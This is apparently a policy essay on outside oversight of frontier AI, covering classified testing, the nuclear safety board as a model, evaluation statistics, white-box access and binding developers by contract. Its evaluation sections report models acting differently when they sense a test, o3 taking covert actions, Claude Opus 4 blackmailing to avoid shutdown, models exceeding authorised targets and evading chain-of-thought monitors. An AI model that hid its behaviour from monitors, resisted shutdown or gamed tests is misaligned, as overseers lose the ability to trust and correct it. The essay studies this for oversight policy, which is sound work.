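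Courts are a weak substitute for outside regulation because the US government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court, without reading the report, upheld the Air Force's refusal to release it. The Air Force declassified the report decades later. It described poor maintenance and, the families argued, contained no military secrets. Someone harmed by a classified AI system could be denied evidence in the same way, and judges may have no good way to tell whether the government is withholding it to protect national security or to avoid embarrassment.

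Overseers would also need people who both understand frontier models and hold security clearances, and there are few of them. American clearances generally require citizenship, which rules out a large share of AI researchers, and investigations can take many months. The most experienced people also tend to come from the companies being examined. Collin Burns left Anthropic to direct CAISI, and the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to the company, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff.

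Finally, classified work produces few public reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name those models or describe the test results. Confidentiality may be reasonable for each test, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether the testing is any good.

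### When the test questions are classified too

Government tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon involve secrets on both sides. The evaluator needs to know the right answers, which are classified. Her questions may be classified too, because they could reveal which steps of the design are difficult. The developer, meanwhile, doesn't want its unreleased model copied. This is the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, and in this case leaking the government's secrets can lead to prison.

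The usual solution is for the developer to make the model available on a government network approved for classified information. Cleared specialists question it there, compare its answers with what they know, and tell the developer only what its staff are allowed to know. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. NIST adds that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what information a model can provide as well as how often it refuses.

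No single agency has all the expertise needed. CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, with ten of its national laboratories, among the first members. The members agreed to work together on developing tests, assessing risks and simulating attacks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

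Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons, shows how classified work can produce something useful outside it. NNSA specialists tested Claude for nuclear risks, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two categories. In August 2025, the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

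So outside testing is still possible despite classification. But an outsider can't easily check the 96% figure, because deciding which conversations are dangerous depends partly on classified knowledge. If a model fails, the developer's engineers may also learn that it revealed something important without learning what it was, which makes the fault harder to fix and the fix harder to confirm.

Nuclear specialists also need enough access to a model to bring out its full capabilities. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that governments will soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without examining models' internal activity, and suggests that sensitive tests could be run in protected, isolated environments. Classified facilities already provide something similar. The larger weakness is that developers can withdraw from these voluntary agreements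 at any time, as The Next Web points out.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is a long-running US example of cleared outsiders overseeing secret government work. It oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, where contractors handle plutonium, radioactive waste and explosives. The board is part of the executive branch but independent of the department.

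Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The weapons complex had put production ahead of safety during the Cold War, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that the Department of Energy could police itself. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, suggests that Congress may have been admitting that internal overseers might compromise safety to meet the programme's goals.

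The Board has five seats. The president nominates experts in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Board has about 110 staff, including resident inspectors (called site representatives) who work permanently at five of the ten sites. In 2020 there were nine or ten inspectors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), for sites that employ thousands of people. They watch daily operations, talk to managers and write weekly reports, which the Board publishes. It is evidently possible to publish regular safety reports on secret work if someone has the job of writing them.

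Some of the Board's findings concern ordinary hazards that can be understood without knowing how a warhead works. In January 2024 it recommended changes to how Los Alamos moves radioactive material around its site, because the safety analysis had left out accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. It also questioned the design of a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, which assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. Outsiders without access to the sites would have had trouble finding these problems.

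The Board publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must accept or reject each one in writing, with public reasons. It can also legally require the secretary to report on a safety issue by a set date. Unlike the government's inspectors at civil nuclear plants, it cannot issue rules, impose fines or stop work. Its powers are designed to make its advice embarrassing to ignore, and they depend on the Board getting the information it needs.

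#### The 2018 dispute over access

The original statute gave the Board "ready access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considered necessary. In May 2018 the department replaced its old manual for dealing with the Board with a new instruction, Order 140.1. The Board's chairman had received a draft only 18 days earlier. GAO later found that the order departed from the statute or from long practice in several ways:

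- It dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary", which left the department to decide what the Board needed.
- It let officials withhold drafts and internal deliberations.
- It exempted facilities in the department's lower hazard categories.
- It defined "public health and safety" as the health and safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers.

Staff at DNFSB (2018) estimated that the order could limit the Board's oversight to 29% of defence nuclear facilities. The Board would have had no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. NNSA also stopped the Board's staff from attending deliberations on the safety of nuclear explosive work at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The staff had attended such meetings since the 1990s.

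The Department of Energy had an argument, since it owned and regulated the sites. Its deputy secretary said that the old manual had blurred the line between the department's responsibilities and those of an outside adviser. The directors of its national laboratories had complained that the Board had become the de facto regulator even for work unrelated to weapons. The department told the Board in its reply that it consistently handed over deliberative information once it had reached a position. But by then the Board has lost its best chance to improve a safety decision. DNFSB (2018) objected that the exemptions also created areas where staff and contractors would not have to cooperate. *Public Comment on Nuclear Safety Boards Access to Information* (2018), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sided with the Board.

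Congress settled the matter in December 2019 by amending the statute. It added the protection of workers to the Board's mission and clarified when the secretary could refuse access. The department issued a revised order in 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed a detailed memorandum on how they would cooperate.

#### The dispute returns

The settlement lasted only a few years. In March 2026 senior department officials sent field offices a memorandum describing the Board as an advisory agency with no power to direct operations. The officials told staff not to provide drafts of safety standards, and to refer to their superiors any request they thought might exceed the Board's authority.

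In its legal answer to the energy secretary in April, the Board argued that the statute lets him refuse a person access only if that person lacks the right clearance or doesn't need the access for their duties (DNFSB, 2026). The memorandum also relied on a provision that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but it omitted the provision's next sentence, which entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

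By July the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The Board could not complete a review of the electrical testers at Pantex, which help keep stray electrical energy out of nuclear explosives. NNSA had also approved permanent exemptions from basic safety rules for two projects there, and it refused to hand over the supporting technical reviews, saying they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported the same complaint in *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). This is the Board's account, but the department's memorandum confirms the policy behind several of the refusals.

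According to the Board, officials justified the eight refusals by writing that documents were deliberative, that meetings were internal, or that the material went beyond the Board's mission. It describes none of the refusals as based on a missing clearance. Clearing the overseers had solved the problem of classification, but the organisation was still reluctant to be watched, as organisations ordinarily are.

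The Board was also running out of members. It had only two from January 2025 and only one, Patricia Lee, after 18 October (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). It needs three for a quorum, and The Spokesman-Review reported that it would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government filled the seats. Some department officials then cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering requests. The Board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. Even so, an administration can evidently weaken an overseer by not appointing members.

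A similar body for classified AI would need better protection on both points. Someone other than the agency it oversees should settle disputes over access, perhaps a court working to a short deadline, and members should be able to stay until their successors arrive. The 2019 law in which Congress strengthened the Board's access also stopped Board members, in most cases, from staying until they were replaced.

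### Is oversight from inside government enough?

Defenders of internal oversight can point out that secret programmes already have several overseers. Agencies have their own safety offices, inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct, and congressional committees control the money. These people have clearances or can get them, and adding another body means more people who might leak. The officials who run a programme are also accountable for it, whereas an outside adviser can demand expensive precautions without having to deliver results. The laboratory directors' complaint shows that this problem is real.

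Inspectors general have some independence and broad rights to see their agency's records. But they work inside the agency, and most of their staff are auditors and investigators, not specialists in reactors or neural networks. The secretary of defense can halt an investigation by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must receive an explanation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once, including those at the defense and energy departments. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate them.

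Congress is more independent of the agencies and can issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and cut off funds, but it has much less time and technical expertise. For the most sensitive military programmes, the secretary of defense can also replace the usual reports with briefings for just the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Legislators who can't discuss a programme with most of their colleagues are unlikely to catch a subtle fault in an AI model.

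The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme shows that internal oversight by Congress can work, but it established what had happened only years after the programme ended. The committee began in 2009 and produced a report of more than 6,700 pages, but the public got only a summary, at the end of 2014. The CIA's inspector general confirmed that, during the investigation, agency officers had improperly gained access to files on a computer network set up for the committee's staff.

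That delay is the critics' best argument for adding outsiders who are present during the work. An AI system that changes every week could go through several versions before a committee scheduled its first hearing. The agency's own safety staff are there every day, but they answer to the people who want the programme to succeed, and there may be fewer of them as the work grows. NNSA's federal workforce fell by nearly 12%, to 1,755, while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War, according to Defense Daily's *GAO*. Outside overseers still need Congress's support. The Board regained its access in 2019 because Congress changed the law, and it again addressed its July 2026 report to legislators.

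## Why access does not guarantee understanding

A statute can give a regulator access to trade secrets, and a clearance can give an inspector access to classified information. Neither solves the problem of complexity, because someone can see everything about a system and still be unable to say how it will behave. If OpenAI gave an inspector the weights, training data, code and internal messages for its latest model, she would face much the same problem as its own researchers, with far more material than she could read and no established way to judge from it whether the model is safe.

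### Why frontier models are hard to judge

In ordinary software, engineers write the rules. If a bank's program blocks transfers above $10,000, an inspector can find the code that blocks them and check that nothing bypasses it. A language model has no such line of code for refusing to help build a bomb. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, and the refusal results from all the weights together. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can link some patterns of internal activity to particular ideas, but they can't yet use those patterns to determine what the model will do in a new situation.

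AI systems are probabilistic, so the same request can produce different results, and it is hard to identify the mechanism behind a harmful one. That also makes it hard to know whether a fix has worked. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made these points at a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

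Frontier models can also do a very wide range of tasks. Developers increasingly use them as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and choose their own steps. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to agents because agents act over time and pursue open-ended goals. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together.

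In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More days on site would have helped the researchers review the material, but probably would not have given them a good way to understand the agents' collective behaviour.

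Finally, models improve so quickly that findings go out of date. METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR too little to find its upper limit. By November, METR researchers were warning that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

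An evaluator can give its findings an expiry date. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended its forecast of the risks from further development to the next six months, provided that progress stayed on trend. This seems sensible, but the trend may not hold. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

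### What a clean test result proves

A perfect test score is weaker evidence than most people would guess. If a model has the same probability *p* of failing each task, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

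Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports only the claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If a company's staff gave the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under that would mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. To rule out more than about one a day, the evaluator would need three million tests without a failure. One failure a day might be acceptable if the failure is a rude reply, but even one would be serious if the model copied its own weights to an outside server.

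OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, built after the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement on the test, but how much risk could remain depends on the number of cases. Zero failures in 100 cases would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

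The calculation also assumes independent tests. If an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, she has 3,000 tests. But if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, she has learned little more than she would have from 30 tests, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

The assumption that tests resemble real use is the hardest to satisfy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length METR's list of systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, which rules out many questions of judgement. The tasks involve no other agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources.

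Differences between test tasks and real work can make a model look better than it is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. This gap is more worrying for safety, because a model that behaves well on tidy tasks may behave badly on messy ones. Running more of the same tests would narrow the bound on how often a model misbehaves, but the bound would still apply only to tidy tasks.

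### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car. Apollo Research centres its May 2026 case for deeper access on this problem, and notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested.

They did so in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. That text also makes an experiment possible. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted how often the model then took covert actions:

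- Removing the reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%.
- Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

o3 behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about being tested, and the ordinary test understated the problem by almost half. An error of that size might be tolerable if it were always the same, because evaluators could correct for it, but nobody knows the correction for a different model. And if a test finds no bad behavior, multiplying the result by a correction factor still gives zero.

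A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Another of its methods, which translates internal activity into text, found such signs 16% of the time where a model had written nothing about being tested. These figures depend on how accurately the methods interpret internal activity, and there are no known correct answers to check them against. There is stronger evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being in a test, in Mythos Preview and in Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

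The problem of evaluation awareness appears to be getting worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. He says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware. If he is right, that model's 0% on the test of whether it goes beyond its target is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Levels of access

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to a model, though they draw the boundaries a little differently.

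| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Seeing what the model does in the situations tested |
| Grey-box | Some information from in between, such as the probability the model gave to each word | Seeing how close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | The weights and the model's internal activity | Looking for things the model doesn't put into words, and changing its internals to see what happens |

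An evaluator may also get things that don't fit on this scale, such as training data, internal documents or conversations with engineers.

Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, is present and affects every black-box result. It wants evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's intermediate activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply). It also wants outsiders to be able to reduce evaluation awareness wherever the developer can. Its underlying principle is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it.

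The o3 experiment is good support for giving evaluators more than question-and-answer access, because nobody could have run it just by sending questions and reading answers. Giving outside evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff also seems a fair default, since a developer can hardly claim that its staff needed a method that outsiders can do without. Apollo's claim that activations are harder to fake than words is plausible, but even if it is true, evaluators may not know how to read activations.

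### The auditing game

The best-known direct test of whether deeper access helps is an "auditing game" from 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and then asked teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. A model can learn to exploit the mistakes these programs make. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model and not just a list of habits.

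Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three uncovered its hidden objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included interpretability tools, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This is encouraging for advocates of access, but only one team in the comparison lost. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which contained documents about the errors the model was exploiting. A real developer's data might contain no such documents. And the teams knew they were in a game and that there was something to find. An auditor who examines a frontier model for three months and finds nothing has to decide whether there was nothing to find or her methods were too weak, and the auditing game offers little help with that.

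### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically in November 2026. They trained auditing networks, which they call probes, on examples with known answers, then tested them on new ones. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

The tasks were estimating a fairness gap between two groups of people, catching a developer that swaps one response for another, and detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion weights.

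For the last two tasks, the researchers scored the probes by how well they separated honest from dishonest responses. The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

| Task | Models audited | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
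|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Catching swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Added about 0.19 to the score in total | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | 4 large language models | Added 0.13 with one hidden layer, then 0.01 or less for each further layer | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with plenty of data |

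The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. Someone who sees enough outputs can estimate it, so a developer that refuses to open up its model could offer more queries instead.

When responses were swapped, more queries and larger probes did not make up for limited access. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at 0.5, because a prediction looks the same whether or not it belongs to the input the auditor sent. Deeper access helped at most stages, and even the last layer opened, the one closest to the input, added information. This is the task in which the developer is cheating, so it gives an auditor who doesn't trust the company the most reason to insist on deeper access.

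The results for lie detection fell in between. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output, and almost all of the benefit came from seeing the one nearest the output. On average, 100 transcripts with that layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. Using 3,000 transcripts with the layer raised the score to 0.98. With Mistral's model, however, extra data could make up for the missing layers, and access to deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

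The probes that scored 0.98 had been trained on only one kind of lie, in which an instruction told the model to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on other kinds, such as a model claiming not to know an answer because the user had said he wanted to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to guessing. More training data usually made this worse, and for some lies so did deeper access, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of their training examples instead of anything general about lying.

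This seems to be the paper's most important result for frontier oversight. An auditor can train a probe only on lies that someone has already identified, but people worry most about lies nobody has seen. An auditor with white-box access and a high score on the available tests could still miss such a lie.

### What would an auditor check?

Brookings distinguishes access from evidence, and asks how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that leading companies have promised to give evaluators access. Transcripts become evidence only when someone states a claim and says what in them would count against it. Without accepted standards, people evaluating AI mostly have to devise both the claim and the way to check it.

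Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks much of the current talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on those tests.

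Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence however they could, and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could debate the conclusions. Readers could also tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one, which is almost impossible if all they get is a verdict. Cotra still sees value in checking companies' commitments, but she thinks shared standards have to wait until people have learned more about the risks.

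The record of tests for scheming supports her. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 UK AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. AISI compared them with research from the 1970s in which excited scientists overinterpreted apes' use of sign language. In one famous test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair so that he wouldn't shut it down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. They reasonably defended this as a way to show what a model is capable of, but a regulator can't learn from the test how often a model would do this at work.

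Evaluation is still useful despite these limits. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect evaluations are much better than the usual alternative of making policy with no evidence. A bad result is often informative even when a good one isn't. For example, if a model breaks out of its test environment, evaluators can conclude that the developer has a problem without a theory of how neural networks work.

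### Checking the company instead of the model

Overseers can also check a lot without understanding the model. As Apollo Research notes, many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. These produce ordinary claims that an inspector can test:

- The company says that a monitor reads every internal session. The inspector compares the server's list of sessions with the monitor's.
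- The company says that only 40 people can copy the weights. She gets the list of permissions and asks someone who isn't on it to try.
- The company says that staff review serious alerts within an hour. She reads the timestamps, or plants a fake alert and waits.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did something similar when it noticed that a safety analysis had left out the possibility of a vehicle going off a cliff. Some AI evaluators already work this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that also covered their models' abilities and alignment. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI's plan for outside evaluation includes checks of critical safeguards and investigations of serious incidents.

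Security testing doesn't depend on interpreting the weights either, but it does take skill. OpenAI reported that CAISI's team at first thought the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. The team found a working attack only after further analysis. A less expert team might have stopped before then and reported that the product was safe.

These checks are probably the most reliable part of AI oversight currently, and delaying them until interpretability improves would be foolish. But they can't establish that a model is safe. An inspector can confirm that a monitor reads every session without knowing whether it would catch a model that hides what it is doing. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted by Mowshowitz. Deciding how strict a company's controls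 need to be also requires knowing how dangerous the model is, which is a hard scientific question.

### The expertise gap

Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a few companies, and governments can't match their pay. The top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, though agencies can pay more for some specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. At the extreme, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

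Some experts will accept less money for public work. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000, a high salary for the British civil service, and it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. But an agency that relies on former company researchers also takes on their former employers' reputations, as Collin Burns's four-day tenure at CAISI showed.

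The companies don't have all the relevant expertise. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that any one organisation would struggle to hire leading experts in every subject that matters to AI safety, so it had worked with outside biosecurity specialists. A government knows more than any developer about nuclear weapons, and probably about foreign spies. It knows least about how the latest models work and how engineers train them, where the knowledge is newest and often unpublished.

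Outside evaluators need help from the companies they examine. At OpenAI, this help can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro. The discussions may matter as much as the files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees tell investigators what they are missing (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). This is a large part of the case for giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees. But the engineers who can best explain a strange result may have caused it, and an evaluator who knows less than they do will find their explanations hard to challenge.

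Evaluators also depend on developers for computing power. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR, which has a staff of 30, takes no money from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, measurements may come some time after a model's release or not at all. Capacity is already limited while outside evaluation is largely voluntary, and auditors will need training when Illinois's annual audits become mandatory.

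## Binding developers by contract

A contract could supply some of the power to act that evaluators lack. If a developer has promised an agency 20 days of outside testing before each release, the agency can sue when the promise is broken. But the promise is worth little if nobody can tell it has been broken, or if breaking it costs the developer less than keeping it.

### What makes a promise enforceable

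In American law a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. The parties must intend to be legally bound, and the terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone broke them. If a developer writes on its website that it will test its models carefully, it has received nothing in return, and "carefully" is too vague for a court to tell whether the developer kept its word. But a developer has almost certainly made a contract if it promises an agency 20 working days of access to the final model in return for $10 million.

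Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A member of the public would struggle to show that she had acted differently because of an AI company's safety policy.

When one side breaks a contract, the other has several possible remedies:

- Damages are money meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They compensate and generally don't punish.
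- Termination lets the injured party walk away from a serious breach and stop performing its own side.
- A court order can make someone keep a promise or stop breaking it. Judges usually grant one only when money would be inadequate, and a contractor generally can't get one against the US government for breach of contract.
- Escrow means that a neutral third party holds money and pays it out only when an agreed condition is met. The injured party then doesn't have to sue and collect.

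Damages work badly for safety promises because an unsafe model mostly harms people outside the contract. If the agency gets four days of testing instead of 20 and nothing goes wrong, it may be unable to prove any loss. The parties can fix a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty.

### Why the public usually cannot sue

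Normally only the parties can enforce a contract. The main exception is for an intended third-party beneficiary, someone outside the contract to whom the parties meant to give a right. For example, the person named in a life insurance policy can sue the insurer even though she never signed it. But if a homeowner hires a gardener and then cancels, a neighbour who would have enjoyed the view can't sue.

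Courts are especially reluctant to find such rights in government contracts, since almost every government contract benefits the public somehow. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a California county said that drug companies had overcharged its clinics, in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. The price limits were meant to protect buyers like these clinics, but the Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue, because the agreements merely restated duties in a statute that gave them no right to do so.

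A contract can avoid this problem by stating who else may enforce it. No developer is likely to accept a clause that lets anyone sue it for damages. A narrower clause might let a state attorney general, or one named nonprofit, seek a court order to stop a release that breaks the testing terms. That seems realistic, though the outsider would still need to learn about the breach.

### Four kinds of promise

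| Instrument | What the developer promises | To whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own safety policy | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards to match | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity, and legal trouble if it deceived people or a statute applies |
| A CAISI testing agreement | Early access for government testers | A government agency | The agency can complain but can't block the release |
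| The White House Accord of September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The president | Nothing in law |
| A government purchase contract | Whatever the parties write into it | The agency that buys | Damages, termination and possibly a fraud claim |

#### Safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be the strongest promise of this kind. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. In February 2026 the company released a third version without the core commitment to pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original, explained the change by writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't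 think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed to competitors who were racing ahead.

Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the old version of its policy, because the company had written the policy and could rewrite it. Changing a contract would have required the other party's consent. But Karnofsky's observation applies to contracts too. The more a company loses when a model crosses a threshold, the more it wants to find that the model hasn't crossed it, and a large contractual penalty would increase that pressure. A contract with a pause clause therefore needs someone other than the company to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

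A commitment also needs someone to settle what its words mean. xAI's policy of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said its own framework was "ambiguous" about whether certain safeguards were required. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could decide the matter. If the commitment were in a contract, a court or an arbitrator could decide, and courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it.

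Breaking a public promise may still be illegal deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, and many states also let customers sue. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can get an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of an earlier privacy order.

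This would probably not help with the dropped pause pledge. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and a sincere promise later withdrawn isn't a lie. A company that claimed to have followed its policy when it hadn't would be much easier to pursue. State laws such as SB 53 also make developers follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic responded to that law with a separate, thinner document. According to Gallagher, that document attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

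#### CAISI agreements

CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but The Next Web states that these "are not contracts". A developer that found a dangerous capability in a new model could legally release the model without submitting it for testing. Companies take part mostly for political reasons, because refusing makes legislation more likely. That pressure has been enough to bring in all five, but it weakens whenever Congress or the White House seems unlikely to act.

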